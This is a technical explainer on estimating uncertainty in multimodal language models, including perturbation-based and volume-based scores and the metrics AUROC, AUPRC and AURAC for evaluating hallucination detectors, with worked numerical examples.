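With these settings, and with every diagonal entry scaled to 1/5, the answers naming three dogs, a horse and a cat score 1.39. Replacing the horse with a golden retriever lowers the graded score to 1.30, as it should, because the retriever partly agrees with the dogs. These scores are not comparable with semantic entropy, because five identical answers score 0.68 at this heat setting, while their semantic entropy is 0.

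This method uses the same samples and entailment verdicts as semantic entropy, so it takes no more computation, and it doesn't need token probabilities. Seifi and colleagues found that it helped most on free-form questions, where ten answers usually fall into five or six clusters. A method that only counts clusters gives most of these questions about the same uncertainty score, while partial agreement between answers still separates them. On multiple-choice questions, where two options either match or don't, the two methods give much the same ranking.

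### Changing the input while keeping its meaning

The methods so far repeat the same question and get different answers through random sampling. VL-Uncertainty also changes the question each time. Zhang and colleagues blur the image with a radius of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and have a small language model reword the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. They pair the images and rewordings in order, from the lightest blur and lowest temperature to the heaviest blur and highest temperature. The multimodal model answers all five pairs, a language model groups the answers by two-way entailment, and the score is the entropy computed from each cluster's share of the answers. The five-sample table above therefore applies to VL-Uncertainty, whose fixed threshold of 1 falls between the table's values of 0.950 and 1.055.

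The changes must preserve meaning, because otherwise a confident model should change its answer. If someone asks which side of the sofa the lamp is on, flipping the picture changes the correct answer from "left" to "right", so a model that answers both versions correctly would seem uncertain. Cropping out the lamp can have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet. Sampling without perturbation correctly classified 72.5% of answers, and their full method 82.1%. When they replaced the blur with changes that can alter the meaning, accuracy was 70.2% for rotation, 67.4% for cropping and 64.7% for erasing part of the image.

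However, some changes that preserve meaning did little better. Random noise reached 73.9% and a change of contrast 71.6%, compared with 72.0% for shifting the image, which Zhang and colleagues class as altering the meaning. The blur did well only at the chosen settings. With radii from 0.6 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, its result fell to 74.3%, a difference of 17 questions. Preserving meaning probably matters, but the final settings may have done better partly because they were chosen on the same questions used for the test.

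How the blurs were paired with the rewordings also made a difference, and random pairing gave 73.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that random pairing can make every pair about equally hard, so the model gets them all wrong in the same way and seems sure. With the ordered pairs, it tends to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, so its answers disagree.

If the question is about small print on a label, even a mild blur may make the print unreadable. The model might then give five different answers to the blurred images, even if it reads the sharp image correctly every time. In that case, the score measures how easily blurring changes the answer, which is related to uncertainty about the original image but not the same thing.

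Uncertainty-o applies the same approach to more kinds of input. For sound, Zhang and colleagues change properties such as volume and pitch, or shift the recording in time. For video, they change the speed, drop frames, or alter each frame as they would a picture. For point clouds, they remove some of the points at random or move them slightly. They compared 24 such changes and found that, as with images, changes that kept the meaning, such as a different playing speed, worked better on average than changes that didn't, such as cropping the frame.

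Uncertainty-o also covers models that produce images, video, sound or point clouds. Zhang and colleagues first tried asking a multimodal model whether two such outputs meant the same thing, but the models did this poorly, and many could not take two point clouds at once. So they have a second model, OneLLM-7B, write a short caption for each output, and they cluster the captions as text. They divide the entropy by its maximum to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the scores if the model produces several kinds of output. Because the method compares only the captions, the score depends on the captioner. If five generated pictures of a street differ only in the number of cars and the captions all read "a busy street", the score is 0.

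The paper gives a mathematical reason why perturbation should work. It derives that the distance between the answers to two perturbed prompts is proportional to the square root of the variance of the model's parameters, a standard way to express what a model has not learned. But the derivation assumes that the parameters are drawn afresh for each prompt, whereas in practice one model with fixed parameters answers all five. The result is therefore better read as motivation than as proof, and the main evidence for the method is experimental.

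One of these experiments varied the number of perturbed prompts. On a set of video questions, AUROC rose from 0.506 with two prompts to 0.554 with five, then fell to 0.549 with ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too many prompts exaggerate the uncertainty, but this drop is small enough to be noise.

### Combining the spread of answers with their probability

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) proposes UMPIRE, a score that needs neither clusters nor a second model to compare answers. UMPIRE samples *k* answers at temperature 1 and takes an embedding and a probability for each from the multimodal model. The embedding is a vector from the model's last layer, read at the end of the answer and scaled to length 1. Answers with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar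 directions. The probability *p*<sub>i</sub> is the product of the answer's token probabilities.

The score adds two terms:

*V* = *U* + α*Q*

*U* = (1/2*k*) log det(ΦΦ<sup>T</sup> + ε*I*)

*Q* = (1/*k*) Σ (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Φ is the table of embeddings, with one row per answer, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers, this shape is a parallelogram with squared area 1 − *c*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, so *U* is about ¼ ln(1 − *c*<sup>2</sup>). *U* is highest, at about 0, when the answers are unrelated and their embeddings are at right angles. It falls as the answers become more alike, to −0.42 at a cosine of 0.9 and −0.98 at 0.99.

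*Q* is the average improbability (one minus the probability) of the sampled answers. For the five brain-scan answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, *Q* is 0.56. Lau and colleagues show that *Q* estimates the chance that two fresh answers would differ in wording, which here is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

A low *Q* also limits how much the meanings can vary. Two answers that differ in meaning must differ in wording, so the chance of a different meaning cannot be larger than the chance of a different wording. If the chance of a different wording is 0.1, a single meaning must have at least 90% of the probability. A high *Q* is less informative because it can come from many meanings or from many ways of writing the same one. *U* helps to tell these cases apart.

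Lau and colleagues give two examples of wrong answers that one term misses and the other catches. Asked to count objects in an image, a model answered "10", and its samples included "6", "7" and "8". The embeddings of digits lie close together, so *U* was low, which suggested certainty. But the model had spread its probability over many numbers, so *Q* was high. In the second example, the model was asked about a "No Littering" sign and answered "Parking" with high probability, so *Q* was low. But the samples also included "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck", whose embeddings are far apart, so *U* was high.

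However, *Q* alone ranked answers as well as the full score did across eight datasets of image, sound and video questions, with an average AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.812 for the full score. The volume term mainly made the score match the actual error rate more closely. It lowered the average calibration error from 0.071 to 0.062, although the error rose on three of the eight datasets.

*Q* also makes the score depend more directly on the image, because the probability of an answer depends on the image. Lau and colleagues recomputed several scores for the same answers after removing the image. UMPIRE got worse, as expected for a score that uses the image, while EigenScore, which measures only the spread of the embeddings, hardly changed.

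The weight α controls the balance between the terms. Lau and colleagues set it so that both contribute about equally on a sample of questions, which requires no labels. For long answers, they suggest adjusting the probability for length. Without this adjustment, *Q* would be close to 1 for almost every long answer, because a product of a hundred token probabilities is almost always close to 0.

### Access and cost

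The table counts the answer itself as one pass.

| Method | What it needs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence or abstention | Text | 1 |
| P(true) | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Token entropy or NLL, from the answer itself | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Token entropy or NLL, from a separate run | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Semantic entropy or KLE, ten samples | Text and a model that compares answers | 11 |
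| VL-Uncertainty or Uncertainty-o, five prompts | Text, a rewording model and a model that compares answers | 6 |
| UMPIRE, *k* samples | Token probabilities and embeddings | *k* + 1 |

The number of passes doesn't include the work of comparing answers. Checking entailment in both directions between every pair of *N* answers takes *N*(*N* − 1) calls to the comparing model, which is 20 calls for five answers and 90 for ten. Seifi and colleagues avoid some of these calls by merging identical answers first, and for multiple-choice questions they compare only the chosen options. Lau and colleagues measured up to about nine seconds of extra computing per question for methods that compare answers in pairs, and less than a thousandth of a second for UMPIRE. In their main experiments, however, UMPIRE used 50 samples per question.

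UMPIRE can also score a closed model indirectly. Lau and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o and fed them to LLaVA-1.5-13B, a much smaller open model, to get the embeddings and probabilities. *Q* then measures how improbable GPT-4o's answers are under LLaVA. This can still be useful, but GPT-4o may well give a high probability to a correct answer that has a low probability under LLaVA.

### The effect of temperature

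Seifi and colleagues generate the answer shown to the user at a temperature of 0.1, which makes token entropy much less useful. In the brain-scan example, the entropy falls from 0.90 at temperature 1 to 0.008 at 0.1. A question on which the model strongly prefers one answer would also score close to 0, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart.

Filtering out unlikely tokens before computing entropy, as Seifi and colleagues do, makes this worse. One of their filters keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. At temperature 0.1, "axial" reaches 90% alone, so the filter removes every other token and the entropy is exactly 0. With two options, this happens whenever the more likely one has a probability above about 56% at temperature 1, so a nearly even split can get the same score as complete certainty.

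To solve this, they run the model once more at temperature 1 and take the entropy from that run, while the user still gets the answer from the first one. On short answers, this raised the AUROC of the maximum entropy from 0.62 to 0.75. Rescaling the probabilities stored from the first run would not give the same result, because a different word at any step changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

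Temperature affects the sampling methods too. At 0.1, nearly all the samples would be the same and the semantic entropy would be 0. A very high temperature causes the opposite error by making even a confident model vary its answers. For example, a model that gives one of two answers a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 has a 5% chance of disagreeing with itself in five samples, but a 38% chance at temperature 2. Zhang and colleagues use this error as an argument for perturbing the input instead.

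The objection is weaker at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lau and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images, and most of the methods they compared with UMPIRE did best near 1.

### The model that compares meanings

Semantic entropy also depends on which answers the comparing model treats as equivalent. Suppose the five answers are "a dog" twice, "a puppy", "a golden retriever" and "a cat". A strict model separates the different kinds of dog, which gives clusters of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and an entropy of 1.332. A lenient model groups all the dogs together, which gives clusters of 4 and 1 and an entropy of 0.500. With a threshold of 1, the detector would flag the answer if it used the strict model but not if it used the lenient one, even though the multimodal model's five answers are the same in both cases.

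Which grouping is better depends on the question. The lenient one suits "What animal is this?" and the strict one suits "What breed is this?" But Seifi and colleagues prompt their comparing model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge only whether one answer entails the other, and the prompt doesn't mention the question. Even with the question, some answers can't be compared without seeing the image. For example, "the red one" and "the one on the left" may refer to the same car.

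Seifi and colleagues did not test other models for comparing answers. They note that semantic entropy, KLE and VL-Uncertainty all used the same model in their experiments, so errors in its comparisons would affect all three methods in similar ways. In the VL-Uncertainty experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model to reword the questions, compare the answers and grade the free-form ones. Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap.

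*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, so it doesn't need an entailment model to compare pairs of answers. It looks for groups that are compact around a central answer and well separated from each other, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and takes the entropy as usual. But answers with similar embeddings can still disagree. In the counting example from Lau and colleagues, "6", "7" and "8" had very similar embeddings. A method that put them in one group would give a low uncertainty score to a model whose answers varied among the three.

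## Scoring the ranking with AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the answers, so it can compare uncertainty scores that come on different scales.

### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose a detector flags every answer whose score is at or above a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- True positive rate (TPR) = wrong answers flagged / all wrong answers
- False positive rate (FPR) = right answers flagged / all right answers

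Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. The table lists the answers from most to least uncertain, with the two rates for a threshold set at each score.

| Score | Answer | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | wrong | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | right | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 3/4 | 1/6 |
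| 0.45 | right | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.35 | right | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.25 | right | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.15 | wrong | 1 | 4/6 |
| 0.10 | right | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | right | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing. Each wrong answer flagged moves the curve up by 1/4, and each correct answer flagged moves it right by 1/6.

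Every step to the right adds a column of width 1/6 to the area under the curve. The column's height is the share of wrong answers that score higher than the correct answer for that step. The six heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, 0.79.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 wrong-right pairs. The wrong answers at 0.95 and 0.80 each rank above all six right ones, the one at 0.55 ranks above five, and the one at 0.15 ranks above two. So 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, or 0.79. The two methods always agree because each column's area is the number of correctly ordered pairs for one right answer, divided by 24.

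A tied pair counts as half. If rounding turned both 0.55 and 0.65 into 0.6, the threshold would pass a right and a wrong answer together. The curve would then move diagonally, with half of the small rectangle below it, and the AUROC would be 19.5/24, or 0.81.

Ties matter most for scores with few values. Abstention has only two values, so its AUROC is 0.5 + (TPR − FPR)/2. Seifi and colleagues tested models on MM-Vet Long, a set of image questions that ask for detailed answers. The models abstained on 3.3% of questions and got about 45% wrong. Even if every abstention had coincided with a wrong answer, the TPR would have been about 7% and the AUROC about 0.54. The measured AUROC was 0.53, so abstention did badly there mainly because the models rarely abstained.

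### What AUROC leaves out

Because only the order counts, AUROC gives no information about whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error.

AUROC also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a mistake falls. The example has two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order: 0.15 and 0.25, and 0.55 and 0.65. Swapping either pair would raise the AUROC by 1/24, to 0.83. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that within any dataset, every such swap raises the AUROC by the same amount. But for someone who accepts only the three most certain answers, the first swap removes the one error among them, while the second changes nothing.

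Base accuracy has no direct effect on the AUROC either. If the table had ten times as many right answers, with much the same scores, the model's accuracy would rise from 60% to 94% and the AUROC would still be 0.79. In practice, a change in accuracy usually changes the scores of the right and wrong answers too, and this can move the AUROC in a misleading direction. For example, if the model also got the answer scored 0.65 wrong, its accuracy would fall to 50%, but the AUROC would rise to 0.88 because the detector would order 22 of 25 pairs correctly.

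Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed that AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse. They tested an image classifier on 10,000 pictures, then counted the 300 correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, even though the altered classifier was no better than the original at any threshold. They conclude that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the scores apply to the same predictions. A higher AUROC alone is therefore not enough reason to choose one multimodal model over another.

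### Scores at or below chance

A score that is the same for every answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. If the AUROC is below 0.5, right answers tend to look more uncertain than wrong ones, and reversing the score would improve it, for example from 0.45 to 0.55.

Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026) found such a case in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*. They tested self-consistency, which involved asking two models each question six times and using the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score. On questions about sound, its AUROC was 0.724 for MiniCPM-o 4.5 but only 0.451 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Gemini's answers agreed slightly more often when they were wrong, which can happen when a model repeats the same mistake. The direction was also reversed on the separate questions set aside for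 calibration, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

Reversing the score for both models would have improved the result for Gemini but ruined it for MiniCPM. The scores alone don't show which direction is right, so Ghinassi and colleagues recommend checking the score on a small labelled sample of each kind of input before using it to filter answers.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

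Although AUROC doesn't depend directly on base accuracy, it can change a great deal with the mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 10 wrong, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 60 wrong. The detector gives every easy question a score of 0.2 and every hard one 0.6. Within each dataset the score is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling the two gives a different result:

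| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | easy | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | 5,400 |
| easy | hard | 10 × 40 = 400 | 0 |
| easy | easy | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| hard | hard | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| All | All | 9,100 | 7,050 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,050/9,100, or 0.77, although the detector's score only shows which dataset a question came from. If the detector had given the easy questions 0.6 and the hard ones 0.2, the pooled AUROC would have been 0.23.

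Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of wrong-right pairs that come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.36, the within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 0.93.

Pooling can change which method appears best. Ghinassi and colleagues also tested a method in which the model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. With MiniCPM's answers pooled over four sets of questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.638 for self-consistency. When they computed the AUROC for each set and averaged the four results, both methods had 0.656. The whole lead came from comparing answers across sets, so they use the average as their main result.

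Questions within one dataset also differ in difficulty. Bulut rebuilt a published predictor that uses a text model's internal state early in its reasoning to estimate whether the solution will be correct. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 for separating correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard problems.

Most of the scores for multimodal models could not pass that test even in principle. Semantic entropy, for example, gives one number per question, and *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that such a score has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. A user who gets one answer per question mainly needs to know which questions to distrust, so this limitation matters less than it may seem. But a high AUROC doesn't show that a score detects what went wrong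 in a particular answer. A simple guess at the question's difficulty might do as well, which makes it a useful baseline.

The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when several kinds of hallucination are compared with the same set of right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If a score has an AUROC of 0.9 for errors that vary between samples and 0.5 for errors that the model repeats, and the two kinds are equally common, the overall AUROC is 0.70. If 80% of the errors vary, it rises to 0.82, although the detector is no better at finding either kind.

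### Sampling error

An AUROC measured on a few dozen questions can be far from the value that a large dataset would give. Hanley and McNeil published a standard formula for this error in 1982. In the form given by *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a paper on gene data, the standard error for *w* wrong and *r* right answers with an AUROC of *A* is:

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*w* − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*r* − 1)(*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*w* × *r*)}

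*Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A*/(2 − *A*)

*Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

*Q*<sub>1</sub> approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both rank above one random right answer, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> the chance that one random wrong answer ranks above both of two random right answers.

LLaVA-Bench, one of the sets that Seifi and colleagues used, has 60 questions, and the models got about 26 of them wrong on average. For an AUROC of 0.68, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.515 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.550, so the standard error is:

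√[(0.218 + 25 × 0.053 + 33 × 0.088) / (26 × 34)] = 0.07

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.54 to 0.82. That is wider than the range of average AUROCs on LLaVA-Bench, from 0.56 for the worst methods to 0.75 for the best. Averaging over twelve models makes those figures steadier than a single model's, but all twelve answered the same 60 questions, so the averages still depend on which questions the dataset includes. A test would need about 600 questions, half of them answered wrongly, to reduce the standard error to 0.02 for an AUROC of 0.75.

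Repeating the experiment with new random seeds doesn't measure this error. Seifi and colleagues report that results varied by at most 0.01 between seeds, but they used the same questions each time. Labelling errors add uncertainty that the formula leaves out.

The precision of an AUROC can depend more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for text models, reports an AUROC of 0.932 on 200 questions, only five of which the model got wrong. The 95% interval is narrow, from 0.883 to 0.976, but it comes from resampling the same five errors, so it cannot reflect kinds of error missing from the sample. A sixth wrong answer with the lowest score would reduce the AUROC to 0.78. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.08, about three times what the interval implies. *HalluScan* advises caution about this result.

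The formula is an approximation, because it uses only the AUROC and the two counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it on 40 real ROC curves with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores. The two methods agreed closely, and the largest differences came from datasets with only eight and sixteen positives.

### Comparing two scores on the same answers

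Researchers usually want to know whether one score is better than another, and the two scores normally apply to the same answers. If a sample happens to contain unusually easy errors, both AUROCs rise together. The difference between them is therefore more certain than the separate errors suggest. As *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* sets out, its variance is:

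Var(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>2</sub>) = Var(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + Var(*A*<sub>2</sub>) − 2 Cov(*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.07. If they were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.10, and a lead of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.044, and the same lead is more than twice its standard error.

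The paired bootstrap estimates this without a formula:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some questions appear several times and others not at all. Each question keeps its label and both of its scores.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the new set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this many times. The default in *pROC*, a package for the statistical language R, is 2,000.
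4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

If the test includes several answers to each question, whole questions should be drawn, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. By default, *pROC* keeps the numbers of positive and negative cases the same in every draw.

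The pairing can change the conclusion. In the experiments by Ghinassi and colleagues on Gemini's answers, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.576 to 0.618 for self-consistency and 0.592 to 0.634 for a score that also used the model's reasoning steps. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference was 0.006 to 0.025, so the second score was probably slightly better.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the leading detector's interval overlapped with a competitor's on every dataset, so it claims no clear winner on any of them. This is reasonable given separate intervals, but a paired test might still have found a difference.

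### When wrong answers are rare

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors with a false positive rate of 10% looks good on the ROC curve, but it flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. If a hospital pays a radiologist to check every flagged answer, 86% of those checks will be on answers that were right.

The precision-recall curve shows it directly. For a detector, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the true positive rate. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average of the precision values recorded each time the detector reaches a wrong answer. In the ten-answer example, those four values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/8, which average 0.81. With ten times as many right answers, the average falls to 0.58, while the AUROC stays at 0.79.

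Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for the precision-recall curve when positives are rare, because people easily misinterpret a low false positive rate. McDermott and colleagues dispute the broader rule that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing methods whenever one class is rare. They found 424 publications that state this rule, 167 of them without citing a source. They think the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes do the most harm.

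They base their argument on the greater weight AUPRC gives to mistakes near the top of the ranking. In the ten-answer example, swapping the answers at 0.55 and 0.65 would raise AUPRC by 0.06, while swapping those at 0.15 and 0.25 would raise it by only 0.02. AUPRC therefore suits a team that can check only a few answers and wants most of its flags to be real errors. It is poor for finding confident errors, which have low scores and affect it least. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are the greater danger.

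AUPRC also needs more care in reporting. A random score has an AUPRC about equal to the share of wrong answers, so 0.4 is no better than chance in the ten-answer example but would be a strong result if only 2% of answers were wrong. AUPRC is also even more sensitive than AUROC to changes in the model's accuracy, and in the experiment by Ding and colleagues it rose from 0.43 to 0.92 as the classifier became less accurate.

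The AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive. Treating right answers as positive and reversing the scores raises the AUPRC of the ten answers from 0.81 to 0.86 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare. Five wrong answers are too few for choosing a detector by either AUROC or AUPRC.

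## Scoring refusals with AURAC

Someone who lets a model refuse the questions it is most uncertain about needs to know how accurate the remaining answers are. The rejection-accuracy curve plots this accuracy against the share of questions refused, and AURAC is the area under the curve. AUROC and AUPRC don't measure this accuracy.

### From refusals to a curve

We can sort the ten answers from the AUROC example, four of which are wrong, from most to least certain. We then keep only the first answer, then the first two, and so on up to all ten, and compute the accuracy of the kept answers each time.

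| Answers kept | Score of the last one | Last one is | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | right | 2/2 = 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.15 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.25 | right | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.35 | right | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.45 | right | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 6/8 = 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.80 | wrong | 6/9 = 0.667 |
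| 10 | 0.95 | wrong | 6/10 = 0.600 |

The AURAC is the average of the last column, 0.778. Farquhar and colleagues call each value in that column the "rejection accuracy at *X*%". *X* is the percentage of answers kept, so rejection accuracy at 80% is the accuracy after refusing 20% of the questions.

A random order would give every subset an expected accuracy of 60%, so the expected AURAC would be 0.600. A perfect order puts the six right answers first. The accuracy is 1 for the first six rows, then 6/7, 6/8, 6/9 and 6/10, and the average is 0.887.

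Only a model that makes no errors can reach an AURAC of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues give as the best possible value in their blog post. Otherwise, even the perfect order scores below 1, because the wrong answers are eventually included. AURAC is an average accuracy, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as the improvement in accuracy from refusing uncertain questions, and Lau and colleagues call it an accuracy gain. Subtracting the base accuracy from AURAC gives the average gain, which is 0.178 in this example.

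### An older metric under another name

Researchers disagree about where AURAC comes from. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a new measure in 2024. Lau and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, and others credit Kuhn and colleagues.

The idea behind AURAC goes back to at least 2009, when Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar used accuracy-rejection curves to compare classifiers that can refuse to answer. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, credit them with computing the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (the share of questions answered), which is effectively the same measure as AURAC.

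Most of the research on this metric uses its mirror image, the risk-coverage curve. Risk here means the error rate among the answers kept. At every coverage, risk is one minus accuracy, so on the same grid of coverage values:

AURC = 1 − AURAC

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. For the ten answers it is 0.222. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) credits AURC to a 2018 paper by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, while Ding and colleagues say they were the first to propose it for evaluating uncertainty scores. The arguments for and against AURC apply equally to AURAC.

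### How base accuracy limits the result

Let *a* be the base accuracy and *c* the coverage. A random order has an expected accuracy of *a* at every coverage, so its AURAC is *a*. With a perfect order, the accuracy is 1 until the right answers run out at *c* = *a*. After that, the kept answers include all the right ones and a growing number of wrong ones, so the accuracy is *a*/*c*. Adding the two parts of the area gives:

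perfect AURAC = *a* + ∫<sub>a</sub><sup>1</sup> (*a*/*c*) d*c* = *a*(1 − ln *a*)

For *a* = 0.6 this is 0.906. The ten answers gave 0.887 because the formula assumes a very large dataset.

| Base accuracy | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A useless uncertainty score on a model that is right 90% of the time therefore has a higher AURAC than a perfect one on a model that is right half the time.

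This effect can be large. Lau and colleagues tested their score, UMPIRE, on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, and on VidMME, a set of questions about videos, using a different model for each. The score ranked the answers fairly well on both, with an AUROC of 0.881 on the images and 0.819 on the videos, but the AURAC was 0.970 on the images and 0.262 on the videos.

UMPIRE's AURAC of 0.262 on video is low mostly because the video model was usually wrong. Under the formula, even a perfect order can't reach 0.262 unless the model gets at least 7% of the questions right. If UMPIRE did better than a random order, the model's accuracy was below 26.2%. With an accuracy of 12%, for example, even a perfect order would have an AURAC of only 0.37.

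High model accuracy also narrows the gaps between methods' AURACs. On VQAv2, Khan and Fu's consistency method had an AUROC of 0.765, well below UMPIRE's 0.881, but the two methods' AURACs were 0.942 and 0.970. A reader who saw only the AURACs might think the methods were almost equally good at finding errors.

### Correcting for accuracy

One way to remove most of this effect is to rescale AURAC so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

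normalised AURAC = (AURAC − *a*) / (perfect AURAC − *a*)

For the ten answers, this is (0.778 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600) = 0.62. The perfect value should come from the same grid as the measured one. Using 0.906 from the formula instead of 0.887 would give 0.58.

Traub and colleagues describe a similar rescaling of AURC that Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2023. An earlier correction, excess AURC, only subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which gives 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109 in the example. Geifman and colleagues meant it to isolate the quality of the ranking, but later work found that it still depends on accuracy.

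Normalising AURAC helps when comparing how well a score works on datasets of different difficulty, but it is a poor way to choose between models. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, AUROC rose when an image classifier got worse. AURC correctly showed the decline, rising from 0.44% to 0.61%, which is the same as AURAC falling from 0.996 to 0.994. But the normalised AURAC, calculated from their figures, is 0.93 for the original classifier and 0.96 for the worse one, so it ranks them in the wrong order, as AUROC does. Ding and colleagues raise the same objection to excess AURC.

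Ding and colleagues argue for the standard curve because it judges the predictions and the uncertainty score together. A hospital choosing between two models will get both the answers and the refusals of the model it picks, so it needs a metric that covers both. One axis of the curve is coverage, which determines how many questions go to a person or a larger model, often the main running cost. The metric also doesn't need right-or-wrong labels. They suggest using it for medical image segmentation with a graded measure of overlap, and the same would work for long answers graded by their share of correct claims.

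Ding and colleagues also prove that if two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve at every point exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point. If one model's curves are better throughout, AUROC and AURAC agree that it is the better model. When the curves cross, the two scores may disagree, because they weight an error's place in the ranking differently.

### The weight of confident errors

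The wrong answer with a score of 0.15 is the third most certain of the ten. If it were the most certain, two right answers would drop below it and AUROC would fall from 19/24 to 17/24. Moving the wrong answer at position 7 up to position 5 instead would lower AUROC by the same amount. But AURAC would fall to 0.628 in the first case and only to 0.741 in the second.

To see why, consider what a single error does to the curve. An error at position *t* out of *N* is among the answers kept whenever the system keeps *t* or more. If it keeps *k* answers, the error lowers their accuracy by 1/*k*. Averaged over the whole curve, it therefore lowers AURAC by:

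(1/*N*) × (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

With ten answers, an error at position 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC, compared with 0.143 at position 3, 0.085 at position 5 and 0.048 at position 7. Moving an error from position 3 to 1 raises the AURC by 0.150, while moving one from 7 to 5 raises it by 0.037. The contributions of the four actual errors, at positions 3, 7, 9 and 10, add up to an AURC of 0.222.

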